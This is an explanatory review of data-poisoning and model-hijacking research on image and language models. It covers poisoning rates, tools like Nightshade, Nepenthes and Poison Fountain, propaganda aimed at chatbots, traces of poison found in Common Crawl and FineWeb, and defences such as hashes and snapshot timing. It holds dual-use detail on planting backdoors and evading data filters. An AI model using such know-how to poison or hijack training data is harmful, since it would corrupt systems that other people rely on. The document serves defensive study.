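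Carlini and colleagues got a comparable result by swapping pictures in LAION-400M. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they misled an OpenCLIP model (an open version of CLIP) 60% of the time. With the same number, they made the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion classify a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Earlier research had poisoned models like CLIP using a dataset of 3 million pictures, with captions chosen by the attacker. LAION-400M is over 100 times larger, and the attacker could not change its captions.

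Graf and colleagues tested something closer to propaganda, trying to make models prefer one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with biased answers, put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and measured how often each one gave the biased answer a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped.

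A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 52.5% of the time. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the figure rose to 71.5%, and even at 0.001% it was 63.7%. Then the researchers gave the models instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, using data without any poison. Most of the effect disappeared:

| Model size (parameters) | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
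|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The figures are for poison that made up 0.1% of the tokens and was written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. Poison without question-and-answer markers, which would look more natural in a comment section, had no effect on the largest model after tuning. Larger models kept proportionally less of the bias, so the remaining effect might be even smaller in a commercial model. However, the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters, which is too few for a confident prediction.

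Even these low poisoning rates require a lot of text. Graf and colleagues trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or about 52 billion tokens for the largest model. Poisoning 0.001% of that would take about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length they used. Poisoning 0.1% would take about a million comments.

### Why 250 documents wouldn't teach a new task

The table shows why these results, even combined with the hijacking papers, don't imply that a few hundred web pages could hijack a large model.

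| Source | What the model has to learn | Poison | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Write gibberish after one phrase | 250 documents | All model sizes |
| Carlini and colleagues | Misclassify one chosen picture | 1,000 pictures | 60% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sort news into five topics | 5,000 pictures | 94–95% |
| Salem and colleagues | Read ten digits | 10,000 pictures | 99% |
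| Salem and colleagues | Sort faces into eight groups | 20,000 pictures | 63% |
| Si and colleagues | Tell good reviews from bad | 6,345 text pairs | 53% (guessing: 50%) |
| Si and colleagues | Tell good reviews from bad | 63,450 text pairs | 85% |

All 250 documents in the gibberish test contain the same pattern, nonsense following a particular phrase. Hijacking data needs a different pattern for each label, with examples varied enough for the model to handle new inputs. Si and colleagues trained their translator on 25 times as many poisoned examples as Souly and colleagues used, and it still did barely better than guessing. Their translator was far smaller, though, and a larger model might have needed fewer examples, since the large version of BART was easier to hijack. That is a reason to test the attack on larger models, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough.

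Clean data probably also interferes more with a hijack than with a backdoor. A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that appears nowhere else, so nothing in the clean data contradicts it. But a picture of a truck that hides a 3 and is labelled "cat" conflicts with every ordinary truck picture labelled "truck". If so, the number of disguised samples a hijack needs could rise with the size of the training set, even though the number needed for Souly and colleagues' backdoors didn't. Zhang's and Si's teams saw little sign of such a rise in their comparisons, but their largest training sets had only 60,000 pictures and 4.5 million sentence pairs.

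The main tests of Osmosis Distillation, the newest low-sample attack, don't show that a hijack could succeed through a real crawl. In those tests, by Shi and colleagues, the model's owner trained only on the attacker's small dataset, with soft labels that a crawler wouldn't collect.

Their test with added real data is more informative. The success rate dropped sharply once the proportion of real data passed 70%. If that means 70% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the owner had added 35,000 real pictures to 500 poisoned ones, and the attack held up until the poisoning rate was about 1.4%, which would be a large advance on 17%. If it means 70% of the mixture, the attack began to fail when the poison fell below about 30%.

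The second reading is more likely. Shi and colleagues report that the owner's accuracy hardly improved until the proportion of real data was above 70%. Their classifiers started at about 68% accuracy or less, which tens of thousands of real pictures should have raised considerably, though a few hundred might not have. If so, the attacker's share of the data mattered a great deal, which is evidence against the idea that a small fixed number of samples would always be enough.

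### Would anyone want to?

Parasitic computing, one of the two motives in the papers, looks weak because the papers' own figures suggest it would save an attacker little money. Si and colleagues give a 2023 price of $0.05 an hour for hosting a text model plus $5 for every 1,000 texts it processes, so an attacker who sorted 10,000 reviews a month would save about $86 a month. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues quoted $0.99 to $2.48 an hour for renting one NVIDIA V100, a chip used to run such models. These prices, and the 2021 hosting prices that Salem and colleagues quoted, are two to five years old and may be quite different now.

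The attacker has a free alternative, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact price. Building the poison requires labelled examples of the hidden task, and anyone who has those can use them to train a classifier openly. The BART model that Si and colleagues trained openly on film reviews was ten points more accurate than their hijacked translator. BART is free to download and runs on an ordinary computer. The attacker wouldn't have to disguise anything, wait for a crawler, or worry that the owner might retrain the model.

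The motive for hijacking is weak for larger models too. Stealing the use of one would be worth more, but a general-purpose language model will sort reviews or news articles for any user who asks. Someone set on misusing a particular service may not need to tamper with its training data, because Ghorbel and colleagues showed that a model trained on clean data can sometimes do a second task.

Attackers had more reason to hijack a model for parasitic use when capable models were scarce. Their remaining reason might be to hide what they were doing, since the incriminating work would run on the owner's servers. But sending thousands of queries to a public service would leave a record there, which an attacker could avoid by running a downloaded model at home.

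Framing the model's owner is the better motive, and it would also make the attack easier. Zhang and colleagues argue that the hidden task needn't be accurate, because the owner can be blamed even if the model performs an unethical task badly, and that one successful case might be enough. If they are right, the attacker could manage with far less poison than we would estimate from the success rates in the table.

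One example would not convince a careful observer that a model had been hijacked, because a ten-label classifier that has never been hijacked gives the "right" answer to one query in ten by chance. To show that a two-label task works 60% of the time, an accuser would need a few hundred queries. In 400 tries, guessing gives about 200 correct answers with a standard deviation of 10, and the hijacked model would give about 240. Running the queries is easy, but the accuser would need a public demonstration with many examples, which would also give the owner plenty of material to investigate.

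A worse problem for image models is that a dishonest accuser could fake a hijack without poisoning anything. The accuser has to run every picture through a private disguising network before it goes into the model. That network could be built to recognise the face or digit itself and then output an ordinary picture from the matching category, such as a cat for every 3. Any normal animal classifier would answer "cat" and so appear to be reading digits. This would be easier than a real hijack and would not need a crawler. The owner could rebut the faked demonstration by showing that a clean model gives the same results on the same pictures.

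Text is again the easier case for the attacker. Ditto's queries need no disguise, and anyone with the two word lists can count the words in the reply. A clean translator wouldn't produce the same pattern, so the demonstration would be much harder to dismiss. It's unclear whether the public, a regulator or a court would then blame the owner for something a stranger had planted. The papers argue the point from imagined cases, such as the toxic-writing contest.

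An attacker with a grudge against a company would also have simpler options. Anyone who could get tens of thousands of disguised samples into the company's training data could instead insert 250 documents that make its model write gibberish whenever a prompt contains a trigger phrase. A reporter could confirm that with a single prompt.

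## Has disguised data from the web reached training sets?

Nobody has publicly documented a case of model hijacking through the open web. People have published material there to damage or influence models, and crawlers have collected some of it. At least one such page has ended up in a public training set. But finding this material online or in a crawl doesn't show that it changed a model.

### Looking for purchased domains

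Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They had looked for split-view poisoning, in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures. Such an attack would change the pictures after the dataset's release and give the domain a new owner, so they compared old and new pictures and checked registration records for the date of the last purchase.

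The researchers started with Conceptual Captions 3M because they had its original pictures. Among domains hosting more than ten pictures, only one had changed hands and now returned pictures that looked different. A domain squatter, someone who buys up lapsed domain names, had acquired it, and it now returned an advertisement in place of every picture. A stricter comparison using hashes found two more candidates. Both still belonged to their original owners, whose registrations had briefly lapsed, and the sites had only re-encoded their pictures.

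The check on LAION-400M was less thorough. Its builders had kept only CLIP's numerical summaries of the original pictures, so Carlini and colleagues compared those with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million pictures (about 45% of the dataset), spread over 4.2 million domains, no longer closely matched the originals. The researchers looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

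The result for Conceptual Captions is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked that dataset in this way. For LAION-400M, the researchers inspected only about one in a thousand of the domains with changed pictures, and ordinary changes were so common that a small attack could easily have gone unnoticed. The search also couldn't have found a hijacker who published disguised pictures on their own site from the start, since neither the pictures nor the domain's owner would have changed.

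### Nightshade

The people most openly trying to poison image models are artists who object to companies training on their work. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool that slightly alters an artist's picture before it is posted. The picture looks the same to a person, but the features a model computes from it are closer to those of a different subject. The idea is similar to the Camouflager, and the picture is expected to reach the training set by a similar route, when a model owner's crawler collects it with its caption.

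Shan and colleagues altered pictures so that an image generator trained on them would draw the wrong thing. In one test, the pictures made SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. The researchers report a high probability of success with only 50 altered pictures. Pictures with plainly false captions could also make a generator draw the wrong thing for a word, but it took 500 to 1,000 of them.

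These numbers are small because the poison competes only with clean pictures of the same subject. Shan and colleagues examined a dataset of 600 million captioned pictures and found that about 0.1% of them were paired with the word "dog". More than 92% of the nouns they checked were each paired with fewer than 240,000 pictures. Ordinary pictures of a subject also vary widely, so their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas Nightshade's pictures all push it in the same direction. A hijack would probably need more poisoned pictures because it has to teach the model a whole set of categories.

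Shan and colleagues see the tool as a deterrent. Artists can ask crawlers to stay away or put their names on opt-out lists, but model owners can ignore both. If unauthorised pictures might damage a model, its owner has a reason to respect such requests. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts for dragons, and when the researchers poisoned 250 different prompts in SDXL, the model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

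*Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. That shows strong interest, but download counts don't measure how many altered pictures people posted or how many model owners trained on. There is no public evidence that these pictures have damaged a released image generator.

Model owners can now also detect and clean pictures altered by Nightshade. Anyone can run Nightshade, so for *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) made their own altered pictures and trained a detector on them. It caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and it could remove the alterations. According to the University of Cambridge, Foerster said that artists who use tools like Nightshade still risk having their work used without consent. A hijacker's disguising network would be private, so a model owner couldn't use it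 to make examples for training a detector.

### Tarpits and Poison Fountain

Other tools target crawlers that collect text. A crawler tarpit is a program that answers a crawler with an endless supply of generated pages, each linking to more. The best known is Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous programmer called Aaron B released in January 2025. It writes its pages with a Markov chain, which picks each word according to what tends to follow the previous ones in a sample of real text. The sentences seem plausible for a few words at a time but make no sense as a whole. Iocaine, a similar tool, produces pages of titles and links with no article.

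Poison Fountain, which appeared around the end of 2025, targets the models themselves. Supporters who own websites forward crawlers' requests to the project's server, which replies with freshly generated text or code that reads normally but contains deliberate errors.

The people who run these tools state their aims openly. In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B said that boycotts and voting no longer worked and that those in power had to feel "real pain". Nepenthes's website warns that the program is deliberately malicious and suggests using it either to hide a site's real pages among fake ones or to waste AI companies' resources. Poison Fountain's website calls machine intelligence a threat to humanity and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles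 Brains of AI Systems*, reports an anonymous member's claim that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. The member also argued that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread worldwide.

*Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), an essay in Stuff, defends data poisoning more generally. It compares the practice to the Alabama bus boycott and to farm workers who broke machinery during labour disputes.

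One objection is that poisoning harms the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that it adds to the misinformation critics already complain about. According to the article, large AI companies filter their data, while the systems used in hospitals and banks often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. Poisoning might therefore damage those systems more than it damages the companies that protesters dislike. Tarpits also have a drawback, because a trapped crawler continues to consume resources, according to PC Gamer's *Coder creates an infinite maze to snare AI bots*.

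Others doubt that the tools work. Someone claiming to run an AI company said that crawlers could easily avoid a tarpit like Nepenthes. Aaron B replied that the program had logged millions of visits and that even Google's crawler had failed to avoid it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found scepticism among supporters too, in 46% of the Reddit threads in which anti-AI communities announced new tools. The movement may also be smaller than the press coverage suggests. Of 931,640 posts in the study, 151 discussed data poisoning as a concrete action, though that count excludes most posts about Nightshade. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's forum.

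### What the crawlers stored

*Anti-AI in the Wild* also looked for the tools' output in Common Crawl's six releases from January to June 2026. The researchers gathered 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit and kept the eight that users had identified as serving generated pages. They searched the releases' index for each site and downloaded every stored page to check that it contained a tool's output and not ordinary content. Three of the eight sites had pages containing a tool's output.

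| Site | Times captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's server | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| Home-made tarpit on a blog | 179 | 55 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

If all six releases were about as large as June's, these sites account for roughly one capture in 18 million. Iocaine is missing from the table because no Reddit post in the study disclosed its developer's sites. The researchers still checked two of those sites and found another 4,353 distinct documents.

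The tools' developers ran all three sites in the table. Common Crawl had no record of the one independent site that used Poison Fountain, and the other four independent sites had no usable output, for reasons such as blocking AI crawlers. The study therefore doesn't show that ordinary website owners who install these tools get the tools' output into Common Crawl. It doesn't rule this out either, because it could include only sites that someone had mentioned on Reddit.

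Not every page in Common Crawl ends up in a training set, so the researchers searched FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl releases up to June 2025. Of the three sites, only the Nepenthes maze had pages from that period, 53 in all. The researchers scanned the parts of FineWeb that came from two of the relevant crawls. These parts contain more than 443 million documents and could have included 36 of the 53 pages. The researchers found one, and its timestamp matched Common Crawl's to the second, which leaves little doubt about where it came from.

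The page contains phrases such as "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The researchers also ran archived Nepenthes pages through their own copy of FineWeb's pipeline, and 3.0% passed. At that rate, about one of the 36 would pass, which is consistent with the one page they found.

### Why the filters missed the errors

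The *Anti-AI in the Wild* team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain's server in August 2026 to find out how much of its material was wrong. Three researchers read 322 of them, looking for false facts, broken logic, functions that don't exist and real functions used wrongly. They found at least one defect in 109 of the 164 code samples (66.5%) and in 110 of the 158 text samples (69.6%). One program stored nothing when it had a value to save, because two of its branches had been swapped. A sports report mentioned the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist.

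The researchers then ran all the Poison Fountain code through the curation pipeline of StarCoder2, a publicly documented language model for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2% had defects, so filtering barely changed the error rate.

This happened because the pipeline filters code by its form. It removes near-copies, machine-generated files, and files with overlong lines or too few letters and digits. None of these steps checks whether a program does what it should, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code was syntactically valid.

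Two things limit this result. The researchers didn't audit ordinary GitHub code, which also contains mistakes, so it's unclear how far above normal 66.5% is. StarCoder2 takes its code from shared repositories, not web pages, and the test assumes someone uploads the poisoned code there.

The percentage of text documents that survived depended heavily on the pipeline. The table shows the results for the team's copies of three public pipelines.

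| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0 | 50.8 | 0.1 |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Iocaine | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7 | 15.3 | 0.2 |

Compared with real web pages that passed the language filter, Poison Fountain's text did much worse in FineWeb's pipeline and slightly better in C4's. Of those real pages, 33.2% survived FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8% survived C4's. Poison Fountain's text seems to do better in two of the three pipelines when compared with unfiltered pages, but only 28.1% of those pages were in English, and the pipelines discard the rest.

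When the pipelines removed Poison Fountain's text, it was nearly always because of a single formatting rule, not because the text was wrong. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, and FineWeb's pipeline kept 1.6% of these imitations but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation. DCLM's quality classifier, tested separately from the rest of its pipeline, rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text as good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages.

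The team also tested data from three published poisoning attacks, and its survival rates were within 6.4 percentage points of those for the same data without poison. None of the three was a hijacking attack, so it's unknown how well hijacking data would survive.

The researchers didn't train any models on the tools' output, and they couldn't test the private pipelines of commercial developers. Their study therefore shows that crawlers stored the output and that one page reached a training set, but not that the output affected a model.

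### Propaganda and live search

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and similar sources. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, counted 182 domains and about 3.6 million articles a year. Sadeghi, who led an audit of the network's effect on chatbots for the misinformation monitor NewsGuard, cites this count. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's researchers argue that the network may be intended to make chatbots repeat propaganda, a tactic they named "LLM grooming". In 2026, DFRLab called this intention almost certain.

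In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to relevant questions. This does not show that the network has changed any model, because a chatbot can find a false article through a web search and repeat it even if the underlying model never trained on it. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the finding as an attack on training data, but the NewsGuard statement it quotes is about "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot looks up while answering.

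Two other cases also point to live search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later, far too soon for developers to have retrained their models on the page. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spreads false claims for AI systems to pick up. The article's example of success is also a search answer, a summary in which DuckDuckGo's AI search repeated the group's invented story that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

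In a small study, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids*) found little evidence for the grooming explanation. Chatbots occasionally referred to Kremlin-linked sites, but the researchers attribute this to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have covered so little that propaganda is among the few things available. Lawfare attributes some chatbot errors to false stories that spread widely enough to reach search results, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

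DFRLab's audit found Pravda content in Common Crawl, which is the best evidence that the propaganda could have reached models through training. DFRLab also reports signs that language models had absorbed such content, but calls its evidence early. To show that the pages changed a particular model, researchers would need to compare it with the same model trained without them, which outsiders can't do for a commercial chatbot.

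### Why a real hijack could go unnoticed

None of these cases is a hijack, because nobody gains a hidden service that sorts new inputs by a secret code. Nightshade and Poison Fountain are meant to make models worse at their original tasks, and tarpits mainly waste crawlers' time. Propagandists want a chatbot to repeat certain claims to the public.

The same difference makes a hijack harder to discover. The Poison Fountain and Nepenthes developers announced their tools and addresses because they wanted others to join in, and anyone can check whether a chatbot repeats a Pravda story by asking it. A hijacker would have no reason to announce anything, and nobody without the attacker's code could recognise the second task.

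Searching training data for the poison might not help either. The *Anti-AI in the Wild* team tried to trace Poison Fountain by looking for distinctive strings from its responses. Every error the team had confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses, because the server generates new text each time. The strings that recurred were real names and standard phrases that also appear in ordinary documents. The team found the poison in Common Crawl only because it already knew the addresses. An investigator looking for a hijack would have no list of addresses, and each camouflaged picture combines a different pair of images.

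The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. The amounts that reached Common Crawl are more informative. In six months, the three sites the team traced from Reddit contributed 564 distinct documents, while Si and colleagues' translator needed more than 6,000 altered pairs to do noticeably better than guessing. A determined hijacker might place more, but the altered text would also have to get through filters that removed 97% of the archived Nepenthes pages in the FineWeb test.

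## How can data collectors keep poisoned pages out?

The filters that passed Poison Fountain's faulty code look for spam and bad formatting. Other defences deal with poisoning more directly, by checking that a file hasn't changed, making it harder for attackers to time their edits, or judging whether a page deserves trust. Some are in use, but many are still proposals.

### Checking that a picture hasn't changed

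Storing the pictures with the dataset would stop anyone who buys an expired domain from replacing them. Carlini and colleagues consider this unrealistic for most large collections, for the same reasons that builders choose index datasets. They recommend cryptographic hashes instead.

When the maintainer of an index dataset first collects a picture *x*, they compute its hash, *h* = *H*(*x*), and publish it next to the address and caption. *H* is a standard function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Someone who later downloads a file *x*′ from that address keeps it only if

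*H*(*x*′) = *h*

If the domain's new owner has replaced the picture, the new file's hash differs from the one the maintainer recorded, and the software discards the file. This fully protects against replaced pictures, provided the maintainer computed the hash before the replacement.

Nobody saved LAION-400M's original pictures, so the hashes that its maintainers later published presumably come from a more recent download. If someone had replaced a picture before that download, the replacement would have a valid hash.

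Hashes also don't protect against a page that was already poisoned when the maintainer first indexed it. If a hijacker publishes camouflaged pictures on their own site and an index includes them, the maintainer computes the hashes from the poisoned files. Later downloads then pass the check because the files haven't changed.

The main drawback is the loss of harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues had a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M) and downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023.

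| CC3M pictures | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still matching the original hash | 1.1 million |

A strict check would reject 1.8 million of the 2.9 million available pictures, or 62%. Probably very few of those were malicious, since the team had searched CC3M for purchased domains and found no attack. Most of the sites had presumably resized, cropped or re-encoded their pictures. A newer dataset would lose fewer pictures, because sites would have had less time to change them.

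A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of these pictures. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues don't regard them as a real defence because researchers have shown that attackers can alter pictures to defeat them. A check that tolerates small changes is also poorly suited to stopping hijacks, which depend on small changes.

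After Carlini and colleagues' warning, six datasets began to include picture hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION-5B had previously included hashes only of the addresses and captions, which stay the same when a picture changes.

Publishing hashes doesn't help people who never check them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found only one per dataset that could verify them. The PubFig script checked hashes only if the user ran a separate program. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

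Users must also trust the maintainer. An intruder in the maintainer's systems could change the hashes, or send one user a different index from everyone else's. Carlini and colleagues propose a public record of every address, caption and hash so that users could notice such tampering, much like the public logs that already help people detect fraudulent website certificates.

### Making snapshots harder to time

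Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot depends on predicting when the software will copy an article, so Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order. Let Δ be the time editors take to remove a malicious edit and *T* the time the whole snapshot takes. If the attacker makes the edit just as the snapshot begins, the software captures it only if it reaches that article within the first Δ hours. The chance of this is Δ/*T*, so the share of articles protected is

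1 − Δ/*T* = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896

The calculation uses English Wikipedia's average review time of 2.5 hours and assumes that copying takes 24 hours. Carlini and colleagues report a result of 89.5%. Copying pages in random order should add little time, since copying the English edition already took nearly a day.

The real figure would probably be somewhat lower. In the same data, editors had reverted half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The remaining 10% would outlast a 24-hour snapshot, so the software would capture them regardless of the order in which it saved the pages. It would also capture some of the shorter-lived edits. The calculation also leaves out edits that nobody ever reverts, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't use new accounts to repeat an edit after its removal.

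Smaller editions would benefit less because they take less time to copy. If a snapshot took five hours and review still took 2.5 hours, random order would protect only half of the articles. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest slowing the snapshot down as well.

They also propose delaying the release of each snapshot. Wikimedia would take an initial copy, hold it while editors reviewed recent changes, apply their corrections and then publish it. Editors would catch about 90% of malicious edits with a one-day wait, compared with 50% with a five-minute wait. Wikimedia could accept corrections only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. Everyone who uses the snapshots would get them later, and Wikimedia would have to decide which moderators to trust.

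Both proposals depend on someone noticing the bad edit. An attacker could choose articles that few people watch or a language with few moderators, or could make changes that look fine to a reader but affect a model.

Some corrections also come too late for any practical delay to help. Of 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia wikis, 35.4% were reverted in a later calendar month than the one in which they were made, according to figures on Wikimedia Phabricator, a public site where Wikimedia's engineers track their work. The highest rates were on Wiktionary dictionaries, where bots probably made many of the edits in bulk, so the figure isn't a measure of vandalism.

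Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their paper. But when Wikimedia moved to monthly snapshots and a new set of files in January 2026, it said it preferred the new files because they were more stable. It had earlier explained that the new system would let it guarantee a level of service and retire the old process for exporting page text. Wikimedia did not mention poisoning, random order or a delay for review in either explanation, so any protection from having fewer snapshots seems to be a side effect.

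According to another entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, the new files draw on a table that holds the current version of every page and updates daily. An attacker would presumably have to predict when an edit enters that table instead of when the old software reaches the article, and it is unclear whether this is harder.

Neither proposal would help much with the rest of the web. The owner of a malicious page can leave the poison there for months, so it doesn't matter when the crawler comes. Carlini and colleagues add that a collection like Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version and no curator to spot malicious edits. Web pages also have no normal limit on how much they change between visits.

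### Treating comments separately

Filters usually judge whole pages, so Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software either delete comments or filter them separately, for example by quality or age.

Deleting comments from crawled pages would directly address poisoning through comments, and software can find many comments automatically. Graf and colleagues found them by looking for the code that WordPress and other comment systems leave in a page. Only 3.4% of pages had comments, so deleting them would affect a small part of a crawl and leave the articles in place. Data collectors would need to make exceptions for forums, where users' posts are the main content, and they would miss comments in systems that the software didn't recognise.

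Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. But a good article would then get less weight because of its comment form.

Common Crawl already weights sources in a rough way by taking more pages from well-connected domains. This hinders an attacker who sets up a new site more than one who buys an expired domain, since other sites may still link to the expired domain.

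Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from different crawls and flagging pages where new user-submitted text has appeared. But popular pages get new comments all the time, and many pages have no earlier copy. In Common Crawl's June 2026 release, about 23% of the addresses were new. Pipelines such as Olmo 3's also keep the newest of several near-identical pages, the one most likely to contain a recently planted comment.

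Graf and colleagues did not test any of these proposals. They also list steps that website owners could take, such as requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress appeared on 85% of the pages in their count of comment systems, so changing its default settings could have a large effect, though data collectors can't do that themselves.

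### Requiring several sites to agree

Carlini and colleagues suggest that a collector could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker with one site would fail. Hijacking would become much more expensive, because it needs thousands of different pictures, each of which would have to appear on many sites.

The rule would also remove much ordinary material, since many photographs appear on only one site. The collector would have to know which sites are independent. The Pravda network's 182 domains republish the same sources, so simply counting sites could make their content look like widespread agreement. The collector would also have to count copies before removing duplicates, because that step deletes the copies. Carlini and colleagues leave such details to future work.

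### Checking pictures against their captions

LAION-400M's builders used a CLIP filter, which turns each picture and its caption into lists of numbers and compares them. This filter would probably reject most camouflaged pictures.

The CLIP filter is most useful against pictures on an attacker's own site. To catch pictures that someone replaces later, the person who downloads the dataset would have to run CLIP again on every picture, which takes far more computing than checking hashes. Running CLIP again would keep most pictures that sites had only resized or re-encoded, including many of the 1.8 million that the hash check would reject in CC3M. But it would protect less well than the hash check, because any replacement that fitted the caption would pass.

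Checking a second time that captions match their pictures would probably have stopped one of Carlini and colleagues' own test attacks. To make a model misidentify a picture as an apple, for example, they put that picture in 1,000 places where the caption mentioned an apple. They chose pictures that a model wouldn't ordinarily identify that way, so the captions should have matched poorly. A check for duplicates should also have found the 1,000 copies. The attack's 60% success rate therefore applies to a model owner who runs neither check. Checking for duplicates would do less against a hijacker, who needs many different pictures.

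### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages to improve the quality of the text, and this can also remove poison. Graf and colleagues tested this step by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the pages in paragraphs of up to 225 words. The table gives the results for each kind of planted material.

| Planted material | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
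| Harmful answers to dangerous questions | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |
| A trigger placed next to the harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word | 1.0% |

Rewriting is supposed to keep meaning and change wording, so it removes poison that depends on an exact string but keeps about two-thirds of the planted claims. The claim and its question-and-answer format both survived in only 34.3% of cases. Losing the format could weaken the poison further, because in Graf and colleagues' training tests, the format without question-and-answer markers had the least effect on large models after instruction tuning.

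The owner of a translation model would have to rewrite the translations to remove Ditto's signal, and the new model would then learn largely from the output of the model that rewrote them.

The test used between 257 and 310 documents for each kind of poison, with one rewriting model and one prompt. Graf and colleagues checked only the rewritten text and did not train models on it, so it's unknown how much the surviving claims would influence a model. Rewriting also takes a lot of compute, because a language model has to process every paragraph.

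A similar step might work for images. If the owner had a model write new captions, those captions would replace the attacker's labels, as labels from paid annotators would. The rewriting test covered only text, so this is an inference from how hijacking works.

### What official guidance recommends

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives advice on each kind of web data. The US National Security Agency wrote it with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, mainly for organisations that use AI, such as government departments, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

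For index datasets, the agencies recommend that maintainers publish hashes and that users discard any file that doesn't match its hash. Maintainers should also download the data again from time to time, and remove or flag anything that has changed unless they can confirm it is harmless. That would be a huge task for the largest datasets. By August 2022, LAION-400M's maintainers would have had to review or drop nearly half of its pictures.

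For sources such as Wikipedia, the agencies repeat the proposals for random order and delayed release, and advise users to accept only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. For crawled web pages, they recommend relying on agreement between sites. If an organisation lacks the resources to check crawled data properly, they advise it not to use the data until a system for establishing trust exists.

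This last piece of advice is sensible but hard to follow, because it would rule out web crawls for many small developers, who are among the more plausible victims of a hijack. Large developers have more resources, but the agencies concede that prescribing exact methods for filtering data at web scale is currently impractical, and they call the task a "best-effort endeavor". NIST also recommends verifying downloads with hashes, and warns that poison in a large collection may be very difficult to find.

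The agencies' suggestion to add more clean data may give false reassurance. They say that if there are few poisoned examples, clean data can outnumber them and make the model "forget" them. But extra clean text didn't stop Souly and colleagues' backdoors, and its effect on a hijack is unknown.

The agencies also recommend keeping a signed record of where each piece of data came from and how it has changed. If the model's owner later learned that a site was malicious, they could use the record to find everything that came from it and retrain the model without that data. The record wouldn't reveal a camouflaged picture.

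The agencies would like dataset maintainers and model developers to describe their filters and provide evidence that they work. This would help customers but could also help attackers. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects such as Olmo and FineWeb already publish their sources and curation tools, which an attacker could study. They didn't establish how much an attacker would gain, and in their test, revising comments with the filters' feedback barely helped.

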